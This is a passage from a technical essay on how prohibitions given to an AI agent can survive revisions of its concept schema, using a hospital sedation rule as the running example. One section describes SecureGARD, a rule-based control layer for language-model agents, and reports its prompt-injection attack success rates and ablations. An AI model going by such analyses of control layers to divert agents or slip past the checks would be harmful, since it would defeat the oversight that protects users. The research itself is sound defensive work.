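The names *via*, Pump and NeedsSecondCheck are new. Pump therefore counts as empty, so ∃via.Pump and the whole left-hand side do too, and the statement passes. R3's statement, Antihistamine ⊑ Sedative, fails because it contains no new name that could count as empty. This is the right result, since R3 widens the prohibition.

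The test can also reject safe statements. A pharmacist might add a new concept for a side effect and state Antihistamine ⊑ CausesDrowsiness. This statement fails the test because Antihistamine is an old name. It is still safe, because it is true in any situation if CausesDrowsiness covers everything. It passes a variant of the test that treats new concepts as covering everything instead of nothing.

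The hospital has to choose one variant and use it for every statement, because statements that pass different variants can be unsafe together. CausesDrowsiness ⊑ Sedative passes the original test because its left-hand side is a new name. But together, the pharmacist's two statements entail Antihistamine ⊑ Sedative, which is what R3 added. Cuenca Grau and colleagues give a similar pair about research projects. They also prove that statements that all pass the same variant are safe together.

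Real schemas often pass the test. In a library of 300 schemas, Cuenca Grau and colleagues found 96 that import others, and all but 11 of these passed for the names they borrowed. Seven of the 11 used a form of OWL that the theory does not cover. The other four declared one of their own names to be a synonym of a borrowed name, and they passed once the researchers replaced the synonym with the borrowed name throughout.

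### Finding the statements to lock

A program can use the same locality test to extract a module. It starts with an empty module, adds every statement that fails the test, and adds the names in those statements to the vocabulary. Statements that passed before may now fail, so the program repeats the test until it finds no more statements to add.

For the hospital, let Σ contain Forbidden and the names the agent uses to record a dose of midazolam for a child (Administer, *drug*, Midazolam, *to* and Child). Midazolam ⊑ Sedative fails the test and enters the module, which adds Sedative to the vocabulary. The prohibition passed while Sedative counted as empty, but now it fails and enters the module, as do Sedative ⊑ Drug and Child ⊑ Patient. The other two statements of T0, about analgesics and antihistamines, are left out. If the program then applies the opposite variant of the test to the four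 statements in the module, it removes Sedative ⊑ Drug and Child ⊑ Patient. The remaining two, Midazolam ⊑ Sedative and the prohibition, are the ones that prove that dose1 is forbidden.

The choice of Σ strongly affects which axioms are locked. An engineer might include only the names in the prohibition, which do not include Midazolam. Midazolam ⊑ Sedative would then pass the original test and stay outside the module, and R2 could delete it without touching anything locked. The opposite variant would have kept the axiom in the module. *Syntactic vs. Semantic Locality* (Del Vescovo, Klinov and colleagues, 2012) explains that the original test roughly collects the concepts above those in Σ, while the opposite variant collects those below, which are the ones a prohibition on a broad class mainly depends on.

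Locking a module is practical only if it is small. Cuenca Grau and colleagues used the original test to extract a module for every concept name in several well-known schemas. The table shows module sizes for four of these schemas, as a share of the whole schema.

| Schema | Concept names | Largest module | Average module |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED (clinical terms) | 255,318 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| National Cancer Institute | 27,772 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
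| GALEN, full version (medicine) | 24,089 | 29.8% | 3.5% |
| DOLCE-Lite (general categories) | 499 | 37.3% | 24.6% |

Two older extraction methods returned the whole of SNOMED, GALEN and DOLCE-Lite for every name. The new modules are much smaller, but a prohibition usually needs a somewhat larger module than the averages suggest, because the averages are for single names and a prohibition contains several. Schemas also differ in how heavily their concepts depend on one another. In GALEN, many modules contained between 6,515 and 6,535 concepts, over a quarter of the schema, which Cuenca Grau and colleagues attribute to a large cycle of dependencies. Locking a prohibition that depends on this cycle would stop most work on a large part of the schema.

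Del Vescovo and colleagues compared syntactic locality with the full locality test, which uses a reasoner, on 156 schemas of up to 10,000 statements. The two tests gave the same results in every trial on 151 of the schemas, and the differences on the other five were mostly small. Extraction with the syntactic test is also fast, taking between 27 and 169 milliseconds for a module from the largest of those 151 schemas.

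*Safe and Economic Re-Use of Ontologies* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2008) describes a method and a tool for using borrowed names safely and importing only the relevant part of a schema. Neither the method nor the tool was made for prohibitions, but a hospital could combine the techniques for these two tasks into a rule for curators: nobody deletes or rewrites a statement in the locked module, and every new statement has to pass the locality test for all the old names. Cuenca Grau and colleagues' results imply that a revision that follows this rule loses no consequence over Σ and adds none in the old vocabulary.

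This rule would stop four of the six revisions of T0. R2 deletes a locked statement and R5 rewrites one. R3 and R6 fail the locality test, R6 because of the same declaration that made it fail the conservativity check. R1 passes, as it should. But R4 also passes, as it did under the first view, because Infant and Minor are new names on the left-hand side.

The treatment of R5 points to another weakness, which is that the rule blocks any reorganisation of the sedatives, even a harmless one. Even if the pharmacy rewrote the prohibition correctly for the merged class, it could not retire the old one.

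### Protected lists

A protected list is less restrictive. Safety engineers list the consequences that every future version of the schema must still entail, and a reasoner checks each one after a revision. Curators may change anything else, including statements that connect two old concepts. The check uses only ordinary entailment, which existing reasoners compute.

The obvious list for the hospital contains only the original prohibition. This list is almost useless, because a schema entails every statement it contains and none of the six revisions edits the prohibition. All six pass, even R6, which makes the prohibition vacuous but leaves it entailed.

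A more useful list would include particular cases, and also some statements that must not follow:

```
Must follow:       Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Midazolam ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ Forbidden
Must not follow:   Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Midazolam ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ ⊥
Must not follow:   Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Antihistamine ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ Forbidden
```

The first line detects R2 and R5, which both cut the link between midazolam and the prohibition. The second detects R6 because it requires that giving midazolam to a child is still possible under the schema. The third detects R3. "Must not follow" lines are important because additions never remove a consequence, so a list of required consequences alone cannot detect a harmful addition.

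| Revision | Locked module and locality test | Original prohibition only | Longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: define Teenager | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| R2: unlink midazolam | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| R3: count antihistamines as sedatives | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| R4: record children as infants or minors | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| R5: merge sedatives and analgesics | Reject | Accept | Reject |
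| R6: separate act type for children | Reject | Accept | Reject |

The longer list does as well as the locked module here, but only because its lines were chosen with these revisions in mind. If a curator adds Analgesic ⊑ Sedative, the agent will refuse painkillers to children, and no line on the list will reveal it. The locality test would reject that addition even if nobody had thought of painkillers. Neither method detects R4, and adding more lines to the list would not help, because nobody can list a prohibition on sedating minors before the concept Minor exists.

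### SecureGARD

Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, apply a protected list to a working agent. SecureGARD is a control layer for language-model agents that use tools such as email. It translates each tool call into a general type of action, so that the same rules cover different tools with the same function. Its TBox connects types of action with states of the world through four relations:

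| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| requires(a, s) | State s must hold before action a |
| establishes(a, s) | If a succeeds, s holds afterwards |
| invalidates(a, s) | If a succeeds, s no longer holds |
| observes(a, s) | The output of a can show that s holds |

For instance, sending an email requires a verified recipient. The ABox records which states the system has verified during the current task. SecureGARD classifies an action as forbidden if it goes beyond the agent's authority, as waiting if a required state is missing, and as ready otherwise. Only ready actions go ahead. While an action is waiting, the agent can try to obtain what is missing, for example by looking up the recipient's address.

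Xiong and colleagues call the limits of the agent's authority the execution boundary. This boundary depends on the user's request, the tools' capabilities and the origin of the data in each call, and no revision of the schema can extend it. The initial TBox also contains one fixed axiom, which forbids any action that changes the state of the world unless the action serves the user's original goal or an approved change of plan.

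Everything else in the TBox can change, but only before deployment. SecureGARD collects verified training runs and discards failures that came from bad planning, broken tools or unreliable observations. A language model then proposes new axioms on the basis of summaries of what remains. Let Δ⁺ be the statements that a proposal adds to the schema T, and Δ⁻ those that it removes. SecureGARD admits the proposal only if it meets four conditions:

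```
T_Δ = (T \ Δ⁻) ∪ Δ⁺

Supported(Δ, F) = 1
Consistent(T_Δ) = 1
T_Δ ⊨ φ   for every φ in P
Compatible(T_Δ, V) = 1
```

The evidence F from training must support the edit, and several runs of the same task count as one piece of evidence. To support the claim that an action requires a state, the evidence must show that the action can proceed with the state and cannot proceed without it. The revised schema must also be free of contradictions, which the reasoner HermiT checks for. It must entail every statement φ on the protected list P, which OaK's revisions do not have to do. It must also be compatible with V, a separate set of validation runs that can be used to reject an edit but not to support one.

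If several edits are admissible, SecureGARD chooses one that changes the fewest statements, minimising |Δ⁺| + |Δ⁻|. If none is, the TBox stays as it was. The developers then freeze the TBox, and the agent can afterwards update only its records of the current task. The preference for small edits is sensible, but it gives little protection by itself, because even an edit that changes one statement, as R2 and R3 each do, can have large consequences.

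Xiong and colleagues tested the result on ASB, a benchmark that uses hostile text to try to divert agents from their tasks. The axioms came from a different benchmark, AgentDojo. The effects with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model were as follows.

| | Initial schema | Frozen schema |
|---|---|---|
| New axioms | 0 | 24 |
| Protected checks passed | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Successful attacks | 4.3% | 0.0% |
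| Tasks completed without an attack | 36.5% | 34.8% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 31.8% | 32.5% |

The agent became safer, though slightly less useful when nobody was attacking it. The six protected checks are harder to interpret. Some concern the fixed axiom. Adding axioms cannot remove anything that follows from it, so passing these checks is unsurprising if the revision only added axioms. Others concern actions that were ready under the initial schema. A new requirement can turn a ready action into a waiting one, so these checks could have failed. Still, six checks are few for 24 new axioms.

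The fixed part of the system seems to matter more for security than the part that can change. When Xiong and colleagues removed the fixed axiom and its enforcement, attack success on AgentDojo rose from zero to 1.7%, the largest increase in their tests. Removing the reasoning about required states raised it to 0.21%. The rules did not stop every bad action even when the success rate was zero. In 26 of 477 attacked AgentDojo runs, the agent took an action in line with the attacker's aim, although the aim was never achieved.

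SecureGARD also resembles the hospital agent that acts only with permission, because it waits until all the required states hold. A false *requires* axiom makes it wait unnecessarily, but a false *establishes* axiom can make it act too soon. If the schema wrongly stated that drafting an email establishes a verified recipient, the agent could send the email without looking up the address. A list of protected entailments could not detect this addition. The conditions on evidence would have to catch it, with the execution boundary as the next check.

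All 24 axioms use a vocabulary that Xiong and colleagues fixed in advance. A proposal can change how existing concepts are related, as R2 and R3 do, but it cannot add, merge or replace concepts. R1, R4, R5 and R6 have no counterpart in SecureGARD, because each needs a new name. This restriction may itself be a good safeguard, since it rules out failures like R4. But the experiment gives no evidence that a protected list still works when its concepts are replaced. Xiong and colleagues describe SecureGARD's behaviour with rapidly changing tools as underexplored.

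### When new information contradicts the protected part

Anyone who locks part of a schema has to decide what happens when new information contradicts it. Logicians have studied this problem as belief revision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the standard theory grew partly out of attempts to describe changes in norms, such as laws, but researchers who later applied it to norms had to modify it considerably.

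In the standard theory, an agent always accepts new information and gives up old beliefs to make room for it. David Makinson's screened revision (1997) makes an exception for a core of beliefs that the agent may not give up. Let K be the agent's beliefs, and let X be the set of sentences that are immune to revision. The core is X ∩ K, the immune sentences that the agent actually believes. When a new sentence p arrives, there are two cases:

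```
p is consistent with X ∩ K:    accept p and revise K, but remove nothing in X ∩ K
p contradicts X ∩ K:           reject p and leave K unchanged
```

Suppose the core of the hospital agent contains only the prohibition, and a doctor enters that dose1, the midazolam for Anna, is not forbidden. This does not contradict the core, because the prohibition by itself does not imply that dose1 contains a sedative or that Anna is a child. The agent therefore accepts the doctor's statement. But the statement does contradict the prohibition together with the agent's other beliefs, so the agent must give up one of those beliefs. It might give up that Anna is a child, that the vial contains midazolam, or that Midazolam ⊑ Sedative. Giving up the last would result in R2, where the prohibition is intact but the agent may give midazolam to any child.

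The core must therefore contain the rest of the prohibition's module as well as the prohibition itself, so that the agent cannot give up the classification of midazolam. The agent must then give up one of the records about dose1 instead, and if it decides that Anna is not a child, every other rule about children stops protecting her too.

The hospital could put the records in the core too. The agent would then reject the doctor's statement because it contradicts the core, but it would also reject corrections. If a clerk had entered the wrong date of birth and Anna was actually 31, the agent would reject her correct age and keep withholding the drug. Locking the general statements and leaving the records open is probably the better compromise, as long as a person reviews any record that the agent would have to drop.

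A related method, credibility-limited revision, avoids some of this trouble by specifying in advance which sentences the agent may accept. The hospital could exclude statements that a particular dose is not forbidden. A doctor could still correct Anna's age, but could not lift the prohibition for one dose and leave the agent to work out which of its other beliefs must be wrong.

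## Third view: prohibitions must be translated into the new concepts

On the third view, it is normal for concepts to be replaced, and each prohibition must be translated into the concepts the agent now uses. The first two views protect prohibitions by protecting the old vocabulary, which does not help once that vocabulary goes out of use. After R4, the admissions desk no longer records new patients as children, and after R5, the pharmacy no longer records any drug as a sedative. A prohibition written in those words then applies to no new records, even if its text is intact.

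### Bridge axioms

A bridge axiom is a statement that links an old concept to new ones. Two of them repair R4:

```
Infant ⊑ Child
Minor ⊑ Child
```

Suppose the desk records Tom, a new six-year-old patient, as a minor. The second axiom implies that Tom is a child, so T0's prohibition protects him without being rewritten. R4 passes the conservativity and locality tests with or without the axioms, so those tests could not have revealed that the axioms were missing.

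A prohibition on an old concept applies to a new record only if the bridge axioms place the new concept inside the old one. If the hospital had written Child ⊑ Minor instead of Minor ⊑ Child, it would not follow that Tom is a child, and the agent would be free to sedate him. But if the old records used Child for patients under 13 and the new ones use Minor for everyone under 18, then Child ⊑ Minor is true and Minor ⊑ Child is false. Adopting Minor ⊑ Child would then extend the prohibition to teenagers.

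The hospital could also drop the old names and replace each one with a concept in the new vocabulary. Let C\* be the result of making these replacements in C. Logicians call the translation an interpretation of the old schema T in the new schema T′ if T′ entails the translation of every statement in T:

```
For every statement C ⊑ D in T:   T′ ⊨ C* ⊑ D*
```

This condition preserves all of T's consequences, including those nobody wrote down. In any model of T′, if each old name stands for the members of its translation, all the statements of T are true, and so is everything they entail.

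But the condition alone is too easy to meet. If Forbidden is translated as Administer, the prohibition on sedating children becomes the statement that certain acts of administering are acts of administering, which every schema entails and which forbids nothing. The hospital must therefore leave Forbidden unchanged, because the control program looks for that name. It must also leave unchanged every name that the agent's records still use.

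### Mappings that disturb the schemas they connect

A set of bridge axioms between two schemas is called a mapping or an alignment. It can have unwanted consequences for either schema, and Botoeva and colleagues express the requirement that it should not in terms of inseparability, the agreement over a chosen vocabulary that the first view demands. Let B be a mapping between the schemas T₁ and T₂, which use the vocabularies Σ₁ and Σ₂:

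```
T₁ and T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ B are inseparable over Σ₁
T₂ and T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ B are inseparable over Σ₂
```

For prohibitions, the second line needs an exception. The mapping is meant to make the new schema forbid something it did not forbid before, so Forbidden has to stay outside Σ₂. The condition then only prevents the mapping from changing how the other new concepts relate to each other.

Mappings in use often violate the condition. *Detecting and Correcting Conservativity Principle Violations in Ontology-to-Ontology Mappings* (Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini, 2014) examines an oil industry project that needed to connect a database's schema to one that engineers preferred for writing queries. Two of a matching program's proposals were that exploration wellbores in the database schema are the same as exploration boreholes in the engineers' schema, and that they are also exploration wells. Each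 looks plausible, but together they entail that every exploration borehole is an exploration well, which the engineers' schema did not entail. A search for wells then also returns wellbores.

The researchers counted such new links between named concepts in several pairs of schemas. They also wrote a program that removes mappings until few or no new links remain. When there is a choice of mappings to remove, it removes the one to which the matching program assigned lower confidence. The table gives results for five pairs, with each equivalence counted as two mappings.

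| Schemas | Mappings | New links | Mappings removed | New links left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil industry | 102 | 220 | 41 | 0 |
| Mouse and human anatomy | 3,032 | 1,335 | 491 | 3 |
| Two social science thesauri | 6,322 | 42,872 | 3,058 | 40 |
| FMA (anatomy) and National Cancer Institute | 5,821 | 19,799 | 2,175 | 112 |
| SNOMED and National Cancer Institute | 36,405 | over 546,181 | 15,957 | over 1,624 |

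Most of these mappings were not a program's first guesses. Human curators made the anatomy mappings, for instance, and others use them as the standard for judging matching programs. The repair removes between 16% and 48% of the mappings in these five cases. If a removed mapping is the only link between a prohibition and the new records, the repair disables the prohibition.

Solimando and colleagues defend the heavy repair as "better safe than sorry" because they want to avoid unexpected query results. They note that other researchers do the opposite: they assume a new link shows that the original schema was incomplete, and add the link to it. Neither policy is always safe for prohibitions. A new link that places a drug under sedatives may be an error that widens the prohibition or a fact that the old schema lacked, and only someone who knows the drug can tell which.

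Checks of this kind are becoming routine. In 2025, the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which runs contests for matching programs, chose a mapping without any such violations as a main reference. The checks usually compare only the hierarchies of named concepts because, as *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) explains, no algorithm can decide the full condition for OWL 2 DL. But as discussed under the first view, this comparison can miss even the deletion of a prohibition.

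A mapping can also make it impossible for a concept to have any members. Rovai (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, connected IES, a vocabulary that British defence and security agencies use to exchange information, to HQDM, the data model behind Britain's National Digital Twin. When Rovai turned all 13 of an expert's close matches into equivalences, the combined schema contained no contradiction, but 100 more of its classes could not have any members. These included Arrested and Witness, so any prohibition about arrested people or witnesses would have become vacuous. The equivalences also created 218 new links within the original schemas.

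Rovai traced all 100 empty classes to one mapping. A fault in the published HQDM file prevents its class of participants from having members, and the mapping made the IES class of event participants equivalent to that class. Mapping event participants in only one direction, to a broader class, solved the problem.

Rovai's program applies this idea to every match. It tries each direction separately and keeps the strongest link that empties no further classes and adds no new links within either schema. For example, it makes every IES entity an HQDM individual, but not the reverse, which would add 104 links, including one that makes every arrest an entity. This is better than deleting the match, but prohibitions then transfer in only one direction. IES records of entities are covered by a rule about individuals, but a rule about entities does not extend to HQDM records of individuals.

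Getting the direction right does not help if the match is wrong. In IES, an event is something that takes time and has participants, such as a meeting, whereas in HQDM it is an instant with no participants. The matching program LogMap and the two language models that Rovai tested all matched the two concepts because of their names.

### Merging sedatives with analgesics

R5 is harder to repair than R4. It merges Sedative and Analgesic into CentrallyActingDrug, and leaves this schema:

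```
Midazolam ⊑ CentrallyActingDrug
CentrallyActingDrug ⊑ Drug
Antihistamine ⊑ Drug
Child ⊑ Patient
Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Sedative ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ Forbidden
```

Only the last line still contains the word Sedative. The obvious bridge axiom, CentrallyActingDrug ≡ Sedative ⊔ Analgesic, describes the merger correctly, but it and T0 together do not determine which centrally acting drugs are sedatives.

Jung and colleagues describe a test for whether a vocabulary can replace a concept. The concept is implicitly definable in the vocabulary if any two models of the schema that agree on the vocabulary also agree on the concept's members. In one of their examples, a mother is exactly a woman with a child, so a curator could drop the name Mother and write Woman ⊓ ∃child.⊤ instead.

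Sedative fails this test. Two models of T0 and the bridge axiom can each contain a single vial of a centrally acting drug other than midazolam, where the drug is a sedative but not an analgesic in one model and an analgesic but not a sedative in the other. Every name in the new vocabulary has the same interpretation in both models, but Sedative does not. So no definition in the new vocabulary can have exactly the same members as Sedative in every model, however expressive the language.

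That leaves two approximations. CentrallyActingDrug is the smallest new concept certain to contain every sedative, and Midazolam is the largest certain to contain only sedatives.

| Replacement for Sedative | Effect of the translated prohibition |
|---|---|
| CentrallyActingDrug | The agent also refuses painkillers to children |
| Midazolam | The agent may give children any other sedative |

The narrow version is the better translation logically. Botoeva and colleagues discuss a related task, knowledge base exchange, in which the translated schema should agree over the new vocabulary with the old schema plus the bridge axioms. T0 and the bridge axiom entail that giving midazolam to a child is forbidden. They do not entail this for centrally acting drugs in general, because some might be analgesics, so the wide version is a mistranslation by this standard. A hospital might still prefer the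 wide version for a while, since a child who waits for a painkiller is usually in less danger than one who gets the wrong sedative.

A better repair is to keep Sedative as a subclass of the merged class:

```
Midazolam ⊑ Sedative
Sedative ⊑ CentrallyActingDrug
```

The pharmacy still has its single class, and the old prohibition works for midazolam and any new drug that someone places under Sedative. But if a new record describes vial9 only as a centrally acting drug, it does not follow that vial9 is a sedative, so an agent that acts unless an act is forbidden will give it to a child. The merger has removed information from the records that no axiom can restore, so someone has to look at the vial.

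### Forgetting a concept

Curators who merge concepts usually want to get rid of the old names. There is a precise way to do this without losing anything about the names that remain. Jung and colleagues call it forgetting, and its result a uniform interpolant. For a schema T and a vocabulary Σ, a uniform interpolant is a schema T_Σ that meets three conditions:

```
T entails every statement in T_Σ
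T_Σ uses only names in Σ
If T entails a statement over Σ, so does T_Σ
```

To forget Sedative, let Σ contain every name except Sedative. The outcome depends on when the hospital does this. If it forgets Sedative before the merger, it starts from T0 and gets this schema:

```
Midazolam ⊑ Drug
Analgesic ⊑ Drug
Antihistamine ⊑ Drug
Child ⊑ Patient
Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Midazolam ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ Forbidden
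```

Only one statement in T0, Midazolam ⊑ Sedative, makes anything a sedative, so it is enough to delete that statement and replace Sedative with Midazolam everywhere else. A form of Ackermann's lemma, which Jung and colleagues explain, justifies this step. The prohibition still covers midazolam but no longer extends to new sedatives that the hospital buys.

If the hospital instead forgets Sedative after the merger, the prohibition disappears. No remaining statement places any drug under Sedative, so any model of the other four statements can be made a model of the whole schema by giving Sedative no members. Those four statements are therefore the uniform interpolant. A program that removes unused names would cause no alarm, because forgetting never changes a consequence in the remaining vocabulary. The loss happened earlier, when the merger removed the link between midazolam and Sedative.

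Forgetting also has technical limits. Sometimes there is no uniform interpolant. Suppose a hospital uses the concept LoggedStep to require that a logged step follows every dose and every logged step:

```
Administer ⊑ LoggedStep
LoggedStep ⊑ ∃next.LoggedStep
```

Every act of administering then has a next step, which has its own next step, and so on forever. Without the name LoggedStep, each further step needs a separate statement to require it, so no finite list of statements is enough. Jung and colleagues give the abstract version of this example, and a second example showing that such loops are not the only cause of the problem.

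Jung and colleagues report that a uniform interpolant, if it exists, can be triply exponential in the size of the original schema, even for schemas in EL. The proof uses a schema that needs only a few concept names to count the levels of a branching structure in n binary digits. An interpolant that cannot use those names has to list every possible structure of the required depth separately. The length of the list grows like 2^(2^(2^n)), which has 78 digits when n is 3.

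These are worst cases. Programs such as LETHE and FAME can forget concepts in large, realistic schemas. When an interpolant is missing, they add auxiliary names or a special operator for endless repetition. Jung and colleagues also suggest keeping the names that cause trouble, which is often the best choice for prohibitions anyway, as it was for Sedative.

### Translating an agent's goals

The methods so far need someone to write bridge axioms. De Blanc proposed a method that derives the translation from the structure of the two models alone. Each of his models is a finite set of states, rather than a description-logic schema, and one of those states is the true state of the world at any time. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and the current state determines the probability of each sensor reading.

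The designers define the agent's goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state of the old model. To evaluate states of the new model, the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones. A new state may not correspond to exactly one old state, so φ gives the probability of each old state given the new one. The utility of the new state is the average of U over the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

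A good φ should make the two models as similar as possible. De Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse of φ. With both maps, the agent can use either model to simulate the other. For example, it can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the action there, and translating the result back. The maps are good if this prediction nearly matches the new model's own, and if the same holds in the other direction and for sensor reports.

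To make this exact, let M₀ˣ and M₁ˣ be the matrices of probabilities for moving between states when the agent takes action x, in the old and new models. Let A₀ and A₁ be the matrices of probabilities for sensor reports. D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the probabilities in Q approximate those in P and is zero only if they are equal. It is summed over the columns of the matrices. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise:

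```
Sum over all actions x of  [ D(M₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹ M₀ˣ φ) + D(M₀ˣ ‖ φ M₁ˣ φ⁻¹) ]
    +  D(A₁ ‖ A₀ φ)  +  D(A₀ ‖ A₁ φ⁻¹)
```

(The last two terms follow the text of de Blanc's paper. The formula printed there has an extra factor in each of them, which does not fit the dimensions of the matrices.)

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for good maps from random starting points, and the best φ from ten runs is below. Each column shows how a new square is divided among the old ones.

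| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old end squares match the new end squares, and the new middle square corresponds almost equally to the old second and third squares. The old goal gave utility 1 to the fourth square and 0 to the others, so the translated goal gives 1 to the fifth and 0 to the others. The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as its designers would expect.

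### A forbidden square

De Blanc's example does not include a prohibition, but his matrix also shows what would happen to one. Suppose the designers had forbidden the agent to stand on the third of the four squares. This rule gives the old squares the weights 0, 0, 1 and 0, where 1 means forbidden. Multiplying these weights by φ picks out the third row of the table:

```
(0, 0, 1, 0) φ = (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0)
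```

The new fourth square is completely forbidden, and the new third square is forbidden with weight 0.496, so a strict rule has become a graded one. If the designers had enforced the old rule with a penalty of 100, the penalty for standing on the third square would now be 49.6. The agent would stand there for a reward of 60, although it would have refused the same reward for standing on the forbidden square in the old model.

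The designers could make the rule strict again by forbidding every square with a weight of at least one half. The third square is then narrowly allowed. But the corridor is symmetrical, so swapping left and right throughout turns de Blanc's solution into another with the same score. In that solution, the third square has a weight of 0.503, so it is forbidden. Whether the agent may stand there would depend on which of the two solutions the program happened to find.

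Forbidding every square with any weight would avoid this but would forbid too much. A numerical search rarely produces exact zeros, so the rule, read strictly enough, could forbid the whole corridor. The goal of reaching the right end was easier to translate because the agent can see the ends, but it can't directly tell the inner squares apart by what it sees.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and does not expect it to be practical for large models. It also requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same. He says designers could avoid the problem by defining goals in terms of sensor inputs, which do not change when the model does, but rejects this because people care about the world, not the agent's inputs. Inputs can also change for other reasons, as the drug code behind the Boston thyroid alert did.

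### Agents that never change their concepts

One objection to this approach is that a well-designed agent would never need it. Suppose the designers define the agent's goal and its prior (the probabilities it starts with) over the same set of possible worlds. The agent can then never abandon the concepts used to describe those worlds. It will either explain its observations using those concepts or, if no such explanation exists, become more and more confused. In both cases the goal still applies without translation.

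However, the same difficulty can return within the old concepts. Suppose the corridor agent's prior contains only corridors of four squares but allows for squares that take two moves to cross. When the agent finds that the walk from end to end takes one move more than expected, it can conclude that either the second or the third square takes two moves. Both explanations fit everything the agent could ever observe. If it is the third square, the rule covers the third and fourth of the five real squares, and if it is the second, the rule covers only the fourth. The agent can choose between them only by using its prior, which the designers probably did not design with the prohibition in mind. So the goal remains well defined, but it may no longer match what the designers meant.

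De Blanc's proposal also partly answers the objection. He expects the agent to have a probability distribution over many models, with the goal translated into all of them before anyone switches the agent on. Such an agent would not face a crisis later either, but somebody would still have to translate the goal. The objection does not apply to systems like OaK or the hospital agent, because people or other programs revise their schemas from outside.

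### Natural latents

De Blanc's method returns the best translation it can find, even if none is good. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that a good translation must exist under certain conditions. Their theory concerns latents, the variables a model uses to explain what it observes. For example, the temperature of a gas explains thermometer readings, and whether a vial contains a sedative could explain the results of tests on it.

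Consider an old model with a latent L and a new model with a latent N, and two observables, X₁ and X₂. The theory uses three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables:** both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂ together.
- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

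Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Temperature is approximately natural for two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium. Either part reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one part gives no information about the other.

Their first theorem is that any latent N that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines every latent L that is redundant over them, so a translation exists. This holds because everything X₁ and X₂ have in common has to pass through N, and L is something they have in common.

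The second theorem covers the case where L mediates and the old model's designers know only that N will also mediate and that the new model will agree on the observables. They can be certain that N will determine L if and only if L is natural. The first theorem proves the "if" direction. The "only if" direction holds because the new model might use X₁ itself as its latent, since nothing more can be learned about X₁ once X₁ is known, or it might use X₂ in the same way. If L has to be translatable in both cases, each observable alone must determine L, which is the redundancy condition.

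The first theorem is more useful for a prohibition because it only requires the old concept to be redundant. Suppose a patient's wristband and admission form both give a date of birth, so either is enough to work out whether the patient is a child. *Child* is not a mediator, because the two dates agree much more closely than membership of the same age group would explain. But any new model that explains why the dates agree must in effect contain the patient's age, and therefore determines who is a child. A model whose only concepts for age are the Infant and Minor of R4 does not explain the agreement, so the theorem does not apply to it.

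### Two imperfect sensors

Real sensors make mistakes, so exact redundancy is rare. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure how far each condition fails, in bits. Let H(L | N) be the uncertainty about L that remains once N is known. It is 0 if N settles L, and 1 bit if L is still as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin. Let ε_red be the larger of H(L | X₁) and H(L | X₂), and let ε_med be the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once N is known. Their approximate version of the first theorem is:

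```
H(L | N)  ≤  ε_med + 2 ε_red
```

Suppose a barcode reader and a chemical test each report whether a vial contains a sedative. Each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other, and half the vials contain sedatives. After one report, the remaining uncertainty is:

```
−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99  ≈  0.081 bits
```

If the new model's concept mediates perfectly, then ε_med is 0 and at most 0.162 bits of uncertainty remain about whether the vial contains a sedative. For a yes-or-no question, the error rate of the best guess is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so here it is at most about 8%. The actual error may be much smaller. For example, if the new concept is the barcode report, the translation is wrong for 1% of vials.

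The table compares this with three variations. The last column shows the uncertainty before anyone tests the vial.

| Case | ε_med | ε_red | Bound on H(L \| N) | Initial uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors wrong 1% of the time | 0 | 0.081 | 0.162 | 1 |
| Sensors wrong 0.1% of the time | 0 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 1 |
| Wrong 1% of the time; one vial in 100 is a sedative | 0 | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
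| Wrong 1% of the time; new model has only the merged class of R5 | 0.860 | 0.081 | 1.021 | 1 |

The third case has a smaller bound than the first but is worse for safety. Because sedatives are rare, there was little uncertainty to begin with, but over half of it may remain. When the barcode reader reports a sedative, it is right only half the time. The bound is an average over all vials, so it can be small even when errors are common among the few vials that the prohibition concerns.

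In the last case, half the vials in the cupboard contain a sedative and half an analgesic, and the new model records only that they are centrally acting drugs. Within that class the two sensors still agree 98% of the time, and the merged concept does not explain why. The bound exceeds the 1 bit needed to tell a sedative from an analgesic, so it guarantees nothing. As in R5, the theorem protects a concept only against revisions that still explain the observations the concept explained.

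The theorem also does not produce the translation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two sides still have to work out which of their concepts correspond. For the hospital, this means somebody has to write the bridge axioms.

### When the guarantee does not apply

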